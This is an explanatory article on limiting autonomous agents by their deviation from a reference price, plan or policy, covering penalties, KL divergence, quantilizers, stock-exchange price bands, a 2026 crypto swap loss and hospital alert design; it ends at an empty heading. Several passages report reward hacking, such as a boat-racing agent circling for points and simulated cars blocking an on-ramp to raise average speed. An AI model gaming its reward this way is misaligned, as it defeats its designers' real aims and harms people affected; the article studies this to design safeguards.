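# Bounding an AI agent's deviation from a reference price, plan or expected behaviour

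## What does it mean to hold an agent to a reference?

An autonomous agent is a program that chooses its own actions in pursuit of a goal. Some agents buy goods or trade shares, some drive cars, and many of the newest run on language models and do office work. One way to limit such an agent is to restrict how far its behaviour may depart from a reference, which is something its operators already know and accept. Stock exchanges apply this idea when they reject trades too far from a recent price, and AI developers apply it when they train a language model to score higher while keeping it close to an earlier version of itself. In theoretical work on AI safety, the reference is often what would have happened if the agent had done nothing.

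All of these schemes have four parts. The reference, or baseline, is the price, plan, policy, state or level of performance that the operators compare the agent's conduct with. A deviation measure turns the difference into a number. A limit caps that number or sets a penalty for each unit of it. The fourth part, which designers sometimes leave unwritten, is a rule for what happens when the agent reaches the limit.

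Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, put the reference, the measure and the cost into a single formula. Their subject is reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward (a numerical score) as it can. To discourage the agent from disturbing its surroundings, the designer changes the score, in simplified notation, to:

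reward = specified reward − λ × d(state, baseline state)

The specified reward is the one the designer wrote for the task. The baseline state is the one that default or safe behaviour would have produced, d is the deviation measure, and λ (zero or larger) sets the weight of the penalty for deviating. The penalty reduces the agent's reward but never stops the agent.

*From Refusal to Recovery*, by Pandya, Bland and colleagues, describes a safety filter, a tool from control engineering. It consists of a monitor that evaluates each proposed action, a fallback policy that supplies a safer one, and an intervention scheme that switches between the proposed action and the safer one. The paper's monitor predicts future failures rather than measuring distance from a reference, but a limit on deviation needs the same three parts.

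### One purchase at the limit

Suppose a company lets a software agent order spare parts. The reference price of a part is 100, the deviation measure is the percentage by which an offer exceeds the reference, and the limit is 5 percent, so the agent may pay up to 105. Today the only offer is 107, which is 7 percent above the reference.

A hard limit is a bound that the agent's action cannot pass, whatever the gain. The agent does not place the order at 107, whether the part is worth 110 to the company or 10,000. It takes a fallback action instead, such as waiting a day, searching for another supplier, or reporting that it could not buy. If nobody chose a fallback, the agent does nothing, which may leave a production line standing still. Pandya and colleagues make the same point with a car, where an agent can cause an accident by refusing to steer as the car nears an obstacle.

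A soft limit penalizes deviation but doesn't forbid it. Suppose the part is worth 120 to the company, so buying it at 107 gains 13, and the designer sets a penalty of λ for every percentage point above the 5 percent limit. The offer is 2 points over. With λ at 2 the penalty is 4, so the agent still comes out 9 ahead and buys. With λ at 10 the penalty is 20, so it doesn't buy. The agent stops buying once λ exceeds 6.5, but that threshold depends on what the part is worth. If the part were worth 130, the gain would be 23 and the agent would buy even with λ at 10. A designer who sets the penalty therefore can't predict which prices the agent will accept without also knowing what it stands to gain.

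The company can also require a person to decide when an offer exceeds the limit. The agent sends the purchasing manager the offer of 107, the reference and the 7 percent deviation, then waits. This is a hard limit for the agent, which cannot go past 105 alone, but the company can still choose to pay more. Lindner and colleagues suggest that a high value of the penalty term could similarly signal that the designer should give feedback. A request for approval also needs a fallback, because the manager may not answer before the offer expires.

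If the price feed is down, or the part is new and nobody has bought one before, the agent has no reference price. It cannot compute a percentage deviation, so it cannot check the offer of 107 against the limit. A check that fails closed blocks the action whenever it cannot run, so the company buys nothing until a reference price is available. A check that fails open lets the purchase through at any price, whether 107 or 1,070.

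All three designs need a decision on this point, and the penalty is the easiest to get wrong. If the software records the missing deviation as zero, the agent pays no charge and the order looks ordinary. The request for approval is more reliable, since the manager may know what such parts cost, as long as the request makes clear that there was no reference.

The choice of deviation measure matters even in this small example. An offer of 93 also differs from the reference by 7 percent. A measure that ignores direction would block it, and the company would miss a bargain, although some buyers might want such offers blocked because a very low price can point to a counterfeit or a typing error. The size of a deviation is not enough to determine whether it is bad. Lindner and colleagues also conclude that the designer still has to supply some notion of value, even with far more elaborate measures.

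### What to compare

A company could compare the price of a single order with a reference, or it could compare the agent's policy, which is the rule the agent uses to choose actions based on what it has observed. This rule is usually probabilistic. Two buyers may both order from supplier A this morning and still follow different policies, if one picks A nine times in ten and the other picks it half the time.

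| Object of comparison | In the purchasing example | What can slip past |
|---|---|---|
| A single action | The price of this order, against 100 | A long run of orders at 105, each within the limit |
| Probabilities of actions | How often the agent picks each supplier, against an experienced buyer | A small shift in choices with large consequences |
| Resulting states | Stock and bank balance, against what the usual buyer would have left | A harmful route to an ordinary-looking result |
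| Total performance | Savings over the year, against last year's | One terrible order among many good ones |

In a shopping test by Pandya and colleagues, an agent can end up over budget even though no single action looks bad. The cart started with seven items worth $469.89, the budget was $50, and the agent could remove at most five items before checkout. Every removal lowered the total, but in one run an agent built on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, used three of its five removals on items costing $34 or less and reached checkout with a total of $118.98. With a guardrail trained on final outcomes, the total was $40.94.

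Comparing probabilities can mislead in a related way. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) describes a simulation of diabetes care in which a controller's choices of insulin dose stay close to the reference policy's, but the patient's glucose ends up far outside the healthy range.

### Measuring the gap between two policies

For probabilities of actions the usual deviation measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. It is the average log-ratio between the probabilities that two policies give to the actions the first one takes. For an agent's policy π and a reference policy ρ:

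KL(π ‖ ρ) = Σ π(a) × ln( π(a) / ρ(a) )

The sum runs over all actions a. Suppose there are two, ordering from supplier A or from supplier B. The experienced buyer, who serves as the reference, picks A with probability 0.9 and B with probability 0.1. The agent picks each with probability 0.5. Supplier A contributes 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9), or −0.294, and supplier B contributes 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1), or 0.805. The divergence is therefore 0.511 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. If the agent matched the buyer's probabilities exactly, the divergence would be zero.

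Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, interpret the KL divergence using an observer who sees only the orders and doesn't know whether the agent or the buyer placed them. If the agent did, the KL divergence is how much evidence of this the observer can expect to gain.

KL divergence is asymmetric, which matters for limits. Swapping the two policies' roles, so that the average is weighted by the buyer's probabilities, changes the result to 0.368. This asymmetry is one reason KL divergence is not a distance in the ordinary sense.

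KL divergence also rises sharply when the agent often takes actions that the reference almost never takes. If the experienced buyer had used supplier B only once in a thousand orders, the divergence of the agent's even split would be 2.76 nats instead of 0.511. If the buyer had never used B, the divergence would be infinite, and no finite allowance would let the agent use B even occasionally. Cohen and colleagues point out that an outcome that is impossible under the reference remains impossible under any policy at a finite KL divergence from it. So although a KL penalty looks like a soft limit, it rules out any conduct to which the reference gives zero probability.

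In language model training, the reference policy is usually the model after supervised fine-tuning, in which it learns from example answers, but before reinforcement learning. That model already writes fluently and follows instructions. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the coefficient on the KL term as a penalty for moving away from it. Training may raise the probability of an answer to which the earlier model gave a low probability, but doing so lowers the score.

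### Why designers want a reference at all

Without a reference, designers would have to put everything they care about into the reward, and they rarely can. They write a reward themselves or train a second model to estimate one from people's judgements. Either way, the result is a proxy reward, a measurable score that only approximates their real aim. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives this as the reason such training needs some limit on how hard it optimizes the proxy.

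Reward hacking occurs when the agent scores well on the proxy but badly on the real aim. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, cites an agent that learned to circle in a boat-racing game, hitting the same boost repeatedly, because this scored more than finishing the race. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a language model that learns to give long answers because its reward model treats length as quality. A purchasing agent scored on its average discount off the list price might seek out suppliers with inflated list prices.

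Laidlaw and colleagues propose a definition of reward hacking that uses a base policy, some ordinary way of doing the task, as its reference. They use it to decide both which scores are sensible proxies and how bad an outcome must be to count as reward hacking. A proxy is sensible if it correlates with the real aim under the base policy's behaviour, which rules out an agent that maximizes the exact opposite of what its designers want. An agent trained on a sensible proxy is reward hacking if it ends up doing worse by the real aim than the base policy does.

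Their traffic simulation fits this definition. A few self-driving cars were given average vehicle speed as a proxy reward, and they learned to block a highway on-ramp. Highway traffic then flowed freely while the cars on the ramp waited indefinitely. The real aim was to keep total commuting time low. The base policy, which imitated human driving, had a median score of −2.28 thousand on that measure, and the score fell to −57.38 thousand when the cars were trained on the proxy.

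Nobody had thought to write "do not park on the ramp" into the reward. Lindner and colleagues explain that such gaps are common because a designer can fairly easily foresee what the reward needs for the task the agent was built for, but the rest of the reward has to cover everything else that could happen. For the purchasing agent, that might include counterfeit parts, contracts that renew themselves, and advance payment to a firm about to go bankrupt, and the list would still be incomplete. The instruction "buy roughly as our present buyers do" covers most of these problems without naming them, because the present buyers mostly avoid them. People have also arranged their surroundings largely to suit themselves, so leaving things as they are is often a fair first guess at what they want.

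Reward hacking also occurs outside games and simulations. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) says it is already a major issue in production systems, and that it is extremely difficult to design a perfect objective and filter every instance of hacking out of training. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) lists penalties for deviating from a reference policy among the common defences.

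Somebody still has to choose the reference, the measure and the limit, so a sceptic could say that using a reference only replaces one design task with another. Laidlaw and colleagues raise that objection against methods that have the designer write explicit constraints. I think it has less force against a reference only where good conduct already exists and the designer can record it.

 A company with experienced buyers has such a record. A company that builds an agent for a job nobody has done before does not.

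### No better than the reference warrants

An agent held close to a reference inherits the reference's flaws. A clear example is the quantilizer, a design by Jessica Taylor that *New paper* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), summarizes. A quantilizer starts from a reference distribution, such as the actions a human might take weighted by how likely each one is. It ranks these actions by expected score and picks at random from the top tenth, or the top hundredth, rather than always taking the highest-scoring action. Picking from the top tenth can raise the probability of any action at most tenfold, so the expected harm is at most ten times that of following the reference itself. For the top hundredth, it is at most a hundred times.

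In the purchasing example, if the present buyers cause average hidden losses of 2 per order, a quantilizer that picks from the top tenth of their choices causes average losses of at most 20. If the buyers cause losses of 200, the ceiling is 2,000, so the guarantee still holds but is of little use. Carey formally requires the demonstrations to be adequate, meaning that their average loss on everything the proxy leaves out stays below some known amount. He also shows that the guarantee disappears if the part the proxy leaves out can be good or bad without limit.

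Tightening or loosening the limit does not fix a poor reference. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes this problem for penalties in training. If the penalty keeps the agent close to a weak reference policy, the agent cannot become very good, but a smaller penalty lets it exploit errors in the proxy reward again.

The same goes for a plain price limit. If the market price of the part has dropped to 80 and the company's reference is still 100, the agent can pay 105, 31 percent above the market price, without breaking the rule. If the market price has risen to 107, the limit blocks a fair purchase.

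## Where does a reference price come from, and what happens at the edge of a price band?

A company that checks its agent's purchases against a reference price of 100 needs a way to notice when the market has moved to 80 or 107. Stock exchanges have the same problem with thousands of stocks at once. American exchanges recompute each stock's reference price from recent trades, under a scheme called Limit Up-Limit Down (LULD). The scheme allows people to trade a stock only within its price band, a range around the reference price. LULD depends on recent trades, and several of its amendments cover times when these are lacking.

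US stock exchanges use price bands to prevent trades at extreme prices. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, made the scheme permanent in its *Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving the Eighteenth Amendment* (2019). The order traces the scheme to 6 May 2010, when many share prices collapsed within a very short time and then recovered. The exchanges first responded with circuit breakers that paused trading in individual volatile stocks, and in April 2013 they began replacing these with price bands.

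### From recent trades to a band

Two data processors calculate the bands between 9:30 and 16:00. According to the LULD Operating Committee, which administers the plan, the reference price is the arithmetic mean of eligible trades over the previous five minutes. The day's first reference is normally the opening price on the exchange that lists the stock. After 30 seconds the processors can replace the reference, but only if the new mean is at least 1 percent away from the old one. They then compute:

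price band = reference price ± (reference price × percentage)

The percentage is 5 for large companies and heavily traded funds (Tier 1) and 10 for most other securities (Tier 2). Shares priced at $3 or less get wider bands. In the last 25 minutes of the trading day, the processors double the bands for these shares and for Tier 1 securities.

These percentages are meant to match how much a security ordinarily moves, but they do so only roughly. The SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Notice of Filing of the Twenty-Third Amendment* (2023) describes the exchanges' proposal to move nearly all exchange-traded products into Tier 1. The exchanges' 2021 data showed that quotes for unleveraged products in Tier 2 moved slightly less, on average, than quotes for ordinary Tier 1 shares, even though the Tier 2 products had bands twice as wide.

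If a Tier 1 stock opens at $19.60, its 5 percent band runs from $18.62 to $20.58. A few minutes later the mean of recent trades is $19.70, only 0.5 percent higher, so the reference stays at $19.60. When the mean reaches $20.00, which is 2 percent above the reference, the processors adopt it as the new reference and the band becomes $19.00 to $21.00.

Now bad news arrives and people rush to sell. No exchange will execute a trade below $19.00. Cboe, which runs several US exchanges, sets out what happens to each type of order in its *Limit Up/Down FAQ*. By default, Cboe changes the price of an order to sell at $18.50 to $19.00 and keeps it waiting, though the seller can ask to have it cancelled instead. An order to sell at whatever price is available generally executes as far as it can inside the band, and Cboe cancels the rest.

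Once the lowest offer in the market equals $19.00, the stock enters a limit state. The limit state ends if buyers take everything on offer at that price or sellers withdraw their offers. If neither happens within 15 seconds, the listing exchange pauses trading for five minutes. The SEC cites two analyses in which more than 90 percent of limit states ended in under five seconds.

Trading resumes with an auction, in which the listing exchange looks for a single price that matches buyers with sellers. The auction has limits of its own, and they widen with time. The first is 5 percent beyond the edge of the band that caused the pause, and each extension adds the same amount again:

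| Time since the pause began | Lowest price the auction may set |
|---|---|
| First 5 minutes | $18.05 |
| 5 to 10 minutes | $17.10 |
| 10 to 15 minutes | $16.15 |

After the second extension, the stock can reopen as soon as a price is within the limits. If the stock's value has dropped to $17, its price can get there in about ten to fifteen minutes, by which time a mistyped order will probably be gone. The auction price can also serve as the reference for the next band, so the plan slows a fall but doesn't limit how far the price can drop. A gradual decline may never reach the edge of a band, because the reference price falls too.

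A limit state begins only when someone is willing to trade at the edge of the band. If the best bid drops to $18.40, below the band, while the lowest offer stays at $19.60, nobody can execute against that bid, but no limit state begins and no clock starts. This is called a straddle state, and the listing exchange may pause trading if it judges that the stock is trading abnormally. The SEC cites an analysis that found over 140 straddle states a day lasting more than five minutes, more often in thinly traded securities and on days without an opening trade.

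### When there are no trades to average

If nobody has traded a stock for five minutes, the previous reference price stays in force. This is reasonable for a quiet stock on a quiet day, but the rule gives the processors no way to check whether the old price is still fair.

The opening is harder because the opening auction sometimes produces no trade. Until July 2016, the processors used the midpoint between the best bid and the best offer as the reference price when this happened. For example, a fund might close at $40 and open the next day with an offer at $42 and a single bid, carelessly entered at $20, which would put the midpoint at $31. At the time, bands were twice as wide in the first fifteen minutes, so a Tier 1 fund would have a band of 10 percent either way, or $27.90 to $34.10. Nobody would be able to buy at the fair price of $40, and buyers bidding at the upper edge would set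 off a pause.

Amendment 10 replaced the midpoint with the previous day's closing price. For the fund, this gives $40, which is an actual trade price but doesn't reflect overnight news. The exchanges told the SEC that the old references had triggered limit states and pauses at inaccurate price levels. Their data showed a significant drop in pauses after the change, and the SEC's economists confirmed it. An earlier study had found more pauses and more cancelled trades in Tier 2 securities under the bands than under the old circuit breakers. The SEC replied that the study predated Amendment 10, so bad opening references might explain the result.

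A newly listed company has no previous close either. For such a stock, Cboe's check fails closed, rejecting every order on exchanges other than the listing exchange until the listing exchange has held its opening auction and the price bands have arrived.

### The morning of 24 August 2015

On 24 August 2015, prices fell rapidly as soon as regular trading began, when the reference price is least reliable. Amendment 10 did not yet exist, so if a security opened without a trade, its reference price was the midpoint of the bid and ask quotes. The rules also didn't yet require every exchange to wait for the listing exchange's auction after a pause, so a stock could resume trading on very few orders.

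A bad reopening price leads to another pause. Suppose a fund worth $38 resumes trading at $30 because there are few buyers. With doubled bands, the ceiling is $33. Buyers who know what the fund is worth push the price up to $33, and trading stops again, this time because the price is recovering. The bands shrank to their normal width at 9:45. BlackRock, Vanguard, Citadel Securities and other firms told the SEC in a joint letter that this narrowing had impeded price discovery while the market recovered. SIFMA, a securities industry trade association, said the bands had worked to limit panic selling. Both accounts could be right, since a band around a depressed price limits both further falls and recovery.

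Amendments 12 and 13, in force from November 2017, require everyone to wait after a pause for the listing exchange's auction, which gathers buyers and sellers in one place. The exchanges introduced them alongside the widening auction limits described above, to make reopening prices more accurate and so avoid repeated pauses. By April 2019 the exchanges reported stable prices after pauses, including in the volatile markets of February 2018. But they had published no data analysis of the two amendments, and there had been no day like 24 August to test them.

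In February 2020, Amendment 18 ended the doubling of price bands at the opening. More than 21 percent of all limit states and pauses had occurred in the five minutes after the bands narrowed at 9:45. The exchanges' historical data suggested that the change could raise the number of stocks hitting a limit state from 1.3 to 5.5 a day, but the exchanges expected traders to adapt their quotes to the narrower bands. The SEC accepted the tradeoff between wide bands, which let through trades at erroneous prices, and narrow bands, which cause pauses that can keep the market from finding the right price.

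### Overnight trading

These price bands do not apply at night. As US exchanges prepared for longer hours, the exchange MEMX polled staff from more than 20 institutions, market makers and retail trading firms. *Evolving Investor Protections for 24-Hour Trading* (Griffiths, 2025), written by MEMX's head of market structure, reports that 74 percent wanted the bands extended to all trading hours. Only 7 percent thought this could be done without changing the width of the bands or the way the reference price is calculated.

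In April and May 2025, about 1,280 securities traded on an average night, and the median volume was 288 shares, so a five-minute mean would usually have no trades to average. Blue Ocean, an overnight trading venue that runs on MEMX's technology, therefore uses the last exchange price at 19:30 as a fixed reference for the whole night and allows prices up to 20 percent above or below it.

A price band around a fixed reference can block orderly trading, as it would have in the night session of 7 April 2025, amid alarm about tariffs. Tesla traded between $208.56 and $218.24, a spread of less than 5 percent, but those prices were 11.5 and 7.4 percent below the 19:30 reference. A 10 percent band would have cut off trading below about $212, inside that range. Griffiths argues that the problem was the reference rather than the width of the band. Across all Tier 1 stocks above $3, a 10 percent band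 would have excluded 7.2 percent of that night's trading by value. Without the ten most traded overnight symbols, which could plausibly support a moving reference, the figure falls to 3.8 percent.

He recommends a moving reference for heavily traded stocks and a fixed one, with bands of 10 or 20 percent, for the rest. He suggests updating the moving reference after a set value of trades instead of a set number of minutes, so that two or three small trades can't move it. He doubts that pauses help where the reference is fixed, because a pause is useful mainly when the auction that ends it can set a new reference.

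### A tight limit around a ruinous quote

On 12 March 2026 a trader exchanged about $50.4 million for tokens worth about $36,000, using an order whose price limit allowed a deviation of only 1.21 percent. The trader placed the order on a phone, and ordinary trading software carried it out. Neither this loss nor the events of 24 August 2015 were failures of an AI model, but an AI agent that buys through the same kind of interface would face the same limit.

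The trader had deposited USDT, a token worth about a dollar, with Aave, a lending service on the Ethereum blockchain. The trader planned to exchange the deposit for AAVE, the service's own token, which traded at roughly $118. Aave's website passed the order to CoW Swap, where programs and firms known as solvers compete to carry out each trade.

The 1.21 percent was the order's slippage tolerance. Grabina (2026), an engineer at Aave, defines this as how far the final price may depart from the quoted price because the market moves between signing and execution. Price impact, by contrast, is the change in price that the order itself causes, because a large order uses up the cheapest offers and the buyer has to pay more for the rest. The quote already includes price impact, so a slippage tolerance measured from the quote does not protect against it.

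Three solvers sent quotes. The Block's *Aave and CoW Swap publish dueling post-mortems* (2026) reports, from CoW Swap's own account, that the best unverified quotes would have returned $5–6 million worth of AAVE, which was already a loss of about 90 percent. CoW Swap's verification software rejected them because it used an outdated limit on gas, the unit of computing work on Ethereum. The only quote that passed was for about 329 AAVE, worth less than $40,000.

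The software then set the order's limit from that quote. Subtracting 1.21 percent from 329 AAVE leaves about 325. Rekt News' *Price Impact Kills*, by an anonymous author, gives a close figure of 324.94 AAVE for the minimum that the trader signed. Grabina puts the original quote at under 140 AAVE, which is hard to reconcile with that minimum.

Aave's website did compare the quote with the market price. It displayed the warning "High price impact (99.9%)" and required the trader to tick a box accepting a possible total loss. Kulechov (2026), Aave's founder, stressed that the order could not have gone ahead without that confirmation. The system therefore put a hard limit on deviation from the quote, which was a bad reference, but only gave a warning about deviation from the market price, which was a sound one.

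At $118 a token, $50.43 million would buy about 427,000 AAVE, so a 1.21 percent tolerance measured from the market price would have set the minimum near 422,000. No solver could have met that minimum, so the order would have gone unfilled and the trader would have kept the money. Even a limit based on the rejected quotes would have set the minimum above 40,000 AAVE.

With the minimum at 325, almost any bid could still qualify for the order. One solver found a better route and won two auctions in a row, but it submitted neither transaction and then stopped bidding. CoW Swap had no mechanism to detect this pattern. The only remaining bid was much worse, but it met the minimum.

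Coin Metrics' *A $50M DEX Swap With a $36K Outcome* traces the route on the blockchain. The first exchange turned the USDT into 17,958 WETH, a token that tracks Ethereum's currency, worth about $38.2 million. The second sent all of it into a pool on SushiSwap, another trading service, that held about $73,000 in total. Rekt News gives the pool's contents as 331.63 AAVE and 17.65 WETH. A pool of this type sets its price by keeping the product of its two holdings constant, so, leaving out fees:

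AAVE paid out = 331.63 × 17,958 / (17.65 + 17,958) ≈ 331.3

The first 17.65 WETH would have bought half the pool's AAVE, and the remaining 17,940 or so bought most of the other half. By the end, the pool's price had risen from about $118 to about $306,000 per token.

According to Rekt News, the trader received 327.24 AAVE, which is 0.7 percent more than the order's signed minimum. Grabina cites this surplus as confirmation that the swap worked as intended.

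Most of the lost value went to a trading bot and to the company that assembled the block of transactions. Coin Metrics says the bot bought AAVE before the trader did and sold it afterwards, while Rekt News says the bot acted only after the loss had occurred. Either way, the signed minimum was already low enough to allow the loss.

Aave's post-mortem, as quoted by yyctrader in *CoW Swap Points to Legacy Code and Solver Failures in $50M Loss*, gives the primary cause of the loss as routing a large trade through a market with poor liquidity. CoW Swap instead described a chain of failures in its own systems, from the gas ceiling to the solver that didn't deliver, and called a confirmation checkbox "a blunt instrument when the stakes reach $50M". Aave's explanation better accounts for the size of the loss. If everything at CoW Swap had worked, the trader might have ended up with $5–6 million instead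 of $36,000, still losing close to nine-tenths as much. Rekt News adds that, by CoW Swap's account, the specific route blocked by the gas ceiling would have failed anyway. But poor liquidity doesn't explain why the order's limit allowed such a trade.

Aave's previous trading interface had a hard limit of about 30 percent, according to Marc Zeller, whose group had long worked on Aave's governance. Aave replaced that interface in December 2025, and the new one did not keep the limit. Two days after the loss, Aave announced a new limit called Aave Shield. According to The Block, it blocks any swap with a price impact above 25 percent unless the user turns the protection off in the settings. That threshold would have blocked every quote the trader could have received, including the ones that lost 90 percent.

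CoW Swap argued against blocking trades outright because people sometimes need to sell at a terrible price, for instance in a crash. Aave Shield still lets them do this, but it requires more than ticking a checkbox.

The new block compares the quote with a market price, so it depends on that price being right. According to LlamaRisk's *Post-Mortem*, on 10 March, two days before the swap, an update from an automated risk system set the price that Aave's lending business used for wstETH, a token that borrowers use as collateral, about 2.85 percent too low. The error made loans that were within their limits appear to breach them, and it triggered about $26.6 million of liquidations, in which borrowers lose collateral to cover their debts.

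## Should a limit forbid an action or only make it costly?

Aave replaced a warning with a block after its user lost $50 million, although CoW Swap argued that people sometimes need to trade at a terrible price. Anyone who limits an AI agent faces the same choice between a soft limit and a hard one. Let R be the reward that the agent's behaviour earns and D its deviation from the reference. The two designs are then two optimization problems:

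hard limit: maximize R, subject to D ≤ d

soft limit: maximize R − λ × D

Here d is the allowance, in the same units as the deviation, and λ is again the charge for each unit. For some problems, but not others, there is a λ that makes the agent behave exactly as it would under the hard limit.

### When a penalty can replace a limit

Suppose the purchasing agent can pay more than the reference price to get parts delivered sooner. Each extra percentage point buys less speed than the one before, and paying x percent above the reference brings the company a net gain of 10x − x². With no limit, the agent pays 5 percent extra and the company gains 25. Under a hard limit of 2 percent, the agent pays 2 percent extra and the company gains 16.

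At the 2 percent limit, the gain is still rising at 10 − 2x = 6 per percentage point. This rate is the limit's Lagrange multiplier, the extra reward per percentage point from loosening the limit slightly. If the designer replaces the limit with a penalty of λ = 6 per percentage point, the agent maximizes 10x − x² − 6x, which also peaks at x = 2.

The argument carries over to other problems. Let V(D) be the highest reward available at an allowance of D. Suppose V is concave, so that each extra unit of allowance adds no more reward than the one before. A straight line that touches the graph of V at the allowance d then lies on or above the whole graph. If the line has slope λ*, then for every D:

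V(D) ≤ V(d) + λ* × (D − d)

Subtracting λ* × D from both sides gives:

V(D) − λ* × D ≤ V(d) − λ* × d

Therefore, no other level of deviation gives a higher penalized reward than d. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, prove the corresponding result for convex problems, which have this kind of diminishing return, if a Lagrange multiplier exists.

In a convex problem, a strictly feasible point, meaning an option whose deviation is below the limit, usually guarantees a finite multiplier. Suppose the gain from paying x percent extra is √x and the limit is zero, so no option lies below it. An agent with a penalty maximizes √x − λx and pays 1/(4λ²) percent extra, which shrinks as λ grows but never reaches zero.

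As before, the right λ depends on how much the agent can gain. If fast delivery becomes twice as valuable, the gain is 20x − 2x², and an agent with λ = 6 pays 3.5 percent extra. The designer would have to raise λ to 12 to bring the extra back to 2 percent.

### When no coefficient works

Now suppose the agent has three offers and a hard limit of 5 percent.

| Offer | Percent above reference | Gain | Score at λ = 1 | Score at λ = 2 | Score at λ = 3 |
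|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| B | 4 | 14 | 10 | 6 | 2 |
| C | 10 | 30 | 20 | 10 | 0 |

Under the hard limit the agent takes B, the best offer within 5 percent. With a penalty it takes C when λ is below 2 and A when λ is above 2, but never B. Ramirez and colleagues give a continuous example in which the task is to minimize cos(x) while keeping sin(x) below a set level, with x between 0 and π/2. If the level is 0.5, the best x within the limit is about 0.52. Any penalty coefficient below 1 leads to π/2, which breaks the limit, and any above 1 leads to 0, which gives up more performance than the limit requires.

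An agent that chooses at random can partly get around this. If it takes A half the time and C half the time, its average deviation is 5 percent and its average gain is 20, which beats B. Reinforcement learning usually limits averages like this, but at λ = 2 A and C both score 10, so an even split gets the same penalized score as always taking C. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) notes that several policies may maximize the same penalized objective. An average limit also allows half the orders to go 10 percent over, which a cap on each order would not.

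A better penalty charges only for the excess over the limit, as in the earlier example of the part offered at 107:

reward = R − κ × max(0, D − d)

Offers A and B now carry no penalty, C carries a penalty of 5κ, and the agent takes B once κ exceeds 3.2. *Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proves that this penalty has the same solutions as the hard limit for the problem its method solves at each training step, provided κ is at least the largest Lagrange multiplier.

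The shape of the penalty also matters. *CSPO* (2026), a paper on safe reinforcement learning, explains that a smooth penalty, such as the square of the excess, typically matches the hard limit only as its coefficient goes to infinity. This is because the squared penalty on a small enough excess is always less than what the agent gains from it. In the delivery example, with a penalty of ρ × (x − 2)² for going over 2 percent, the agent pays 2 + 3/(1 + ρ) percent extra, which is 2.3 percent when ρ is 9 and 2.03 percent when ρ is 99.

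An agent can still benefit from exceeding a limit if the gain is larger than the penalty on the excess. A designer who doesn't know the largest possible gain could set a very large penalty coefficient to be safe, but *CSPO* warns that large coefficients can make training noisier and the agent too cautious.

### Finding the coefficient

In practice, designers find λ by trial and error. *Evolving Constrained Reinforcement Learning Policy* (2023) tried a range of values on five simulated control tasks and found none that was good for every task. Values of 0.1 or less often gave higher rewards and more violations, while values from 1 to 100 usually gave the reverse.

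Ramirez and colleagues trained a classifier whose average predicted probability for one class had to be at least 70 percent. They tried 20 penalty coefficients spread over six orders of magnitude. The 14 smallest left the average between about 50 and 54 percent, and the other six raised it to 75 percent or more. They acknowledge that a finer search might have found a value that worked, but each trial requires a full training run.

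The alternative is to adjust λ during training. *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (2018) raises it slowly until the agent meets the limit, and *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* also lowers it again when the agent more than meets the limit. The designer then chooses the limit and a step size for the adjustments. On the classifier, 15 of the 20 step sizes that Ramirez and colleagues tried reached the 70 percent target, with 84 percent accuracy. The closest fixed coefficient that met the requirement gave 74 percent.

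The plain version of this method fails to converge on the cosine example unless the designer damps the adjustments. According to *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2025), the method generally solves the constrained problem only approximately, though it is exact under certain conditions. Ramirez and colleagues concede that a model can satisfy a requirement on its training data but violate it in use.

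A constraint in training is therefore weaker than a stock exchange's price band. The agent can exceed the limit while λ is still adjusting, and nothing stops it from doing so again afterwards. To enforce a hard limit in use, the designer needs a separate check that rejects any action that exceeds it.

### The case for each, and for using both

Ramirez and colleagues recommend constraints for non-negotiable requirements and penalties for preferences, partly for the sake of accountability. Anyone can check a 5 percent limit, and raising it to 15 percent visibly relaxes the requirement. Lowering the penalty weight λ relaxes it just as much but can look like routine tuning. They accept that a hard limit can be sharper than the problem warrants, particularly when nobody knows a meaningful threshold.

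A hard limit also blocks justified exceptions, and if every offer is above the limit, the agent can't buy anything. Hospitals have run into the first problem with software that checks prescriptions. Penn Medicine describes a trial of a "nearly hard stop" against prescribing warfarin, a blood thinner, together with an antibiotic that can dangerously strengthen its effect. Clinicians did not reorder the drug within ten minutes after 57.2 percent of the alerts, compared with 13.5 percent in the control group. But the university's review board stopped the trial after six months because four patients had waited too long for a drug they needed, though none were harmed.

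Soft warnings let such patients receive the drug, along with others who should not have. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* reports that primary care clinicians accepted 40 percent of 24,849 drug interaction alerts between 2009 and 2011. The researchers examined 496 overrides by the 62 clinicians who overrode most often, and judged 68.2 percent of them appropriate. A hard limit would have blocked those, but it would also have blocked the inappropriate overrides, some of which put patients at risk of heart damage or a sharp fall in blood pressure.

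Some hospitals make exceptions possible but laborious. *Health Information Technology in Healthcare Quality and Patient Safety* notes that a hard stop may let a clinician continue after a significant step, such as consulting a pharmacist. *Assessment of Unintentional Duplicate Orders by Emergency Department Clinicians* describes a scheme in which doctors had to phone the laboratory to repeat any of more than 1,200 tests. They phoned after only 3 percent of the alerts. The scheme saved $183,586 over two years, not counting the doctors' time. The delay of a phone call is usually acceptable for a duplicate test, but less often for a blood thinner.

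A layered design for the purchasing agent could combine these tools:

| Price above reference | What happens |
|---|---|
| Up to 5 percent | The agent buys freely |
| 5 to 15 percent | The agent may buy, but its score falls with each point of excess |
| 15 to 50 percent | The purchasing software holds the order until a manager approves it |
| Above 50 percent | The purchasing software rejects the order |

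The hard limits make the penalty easier to set, because it only has to outweigh the gains available from deviations between 5 and 15 percent, rather than every possible gain. The penalty in turn discourages the agent from treating a 15 percent deviation as normal. The design still depends on what each layer measures and how far apart the layers are, as Citigroup discovered.

### Citigroup's basket order

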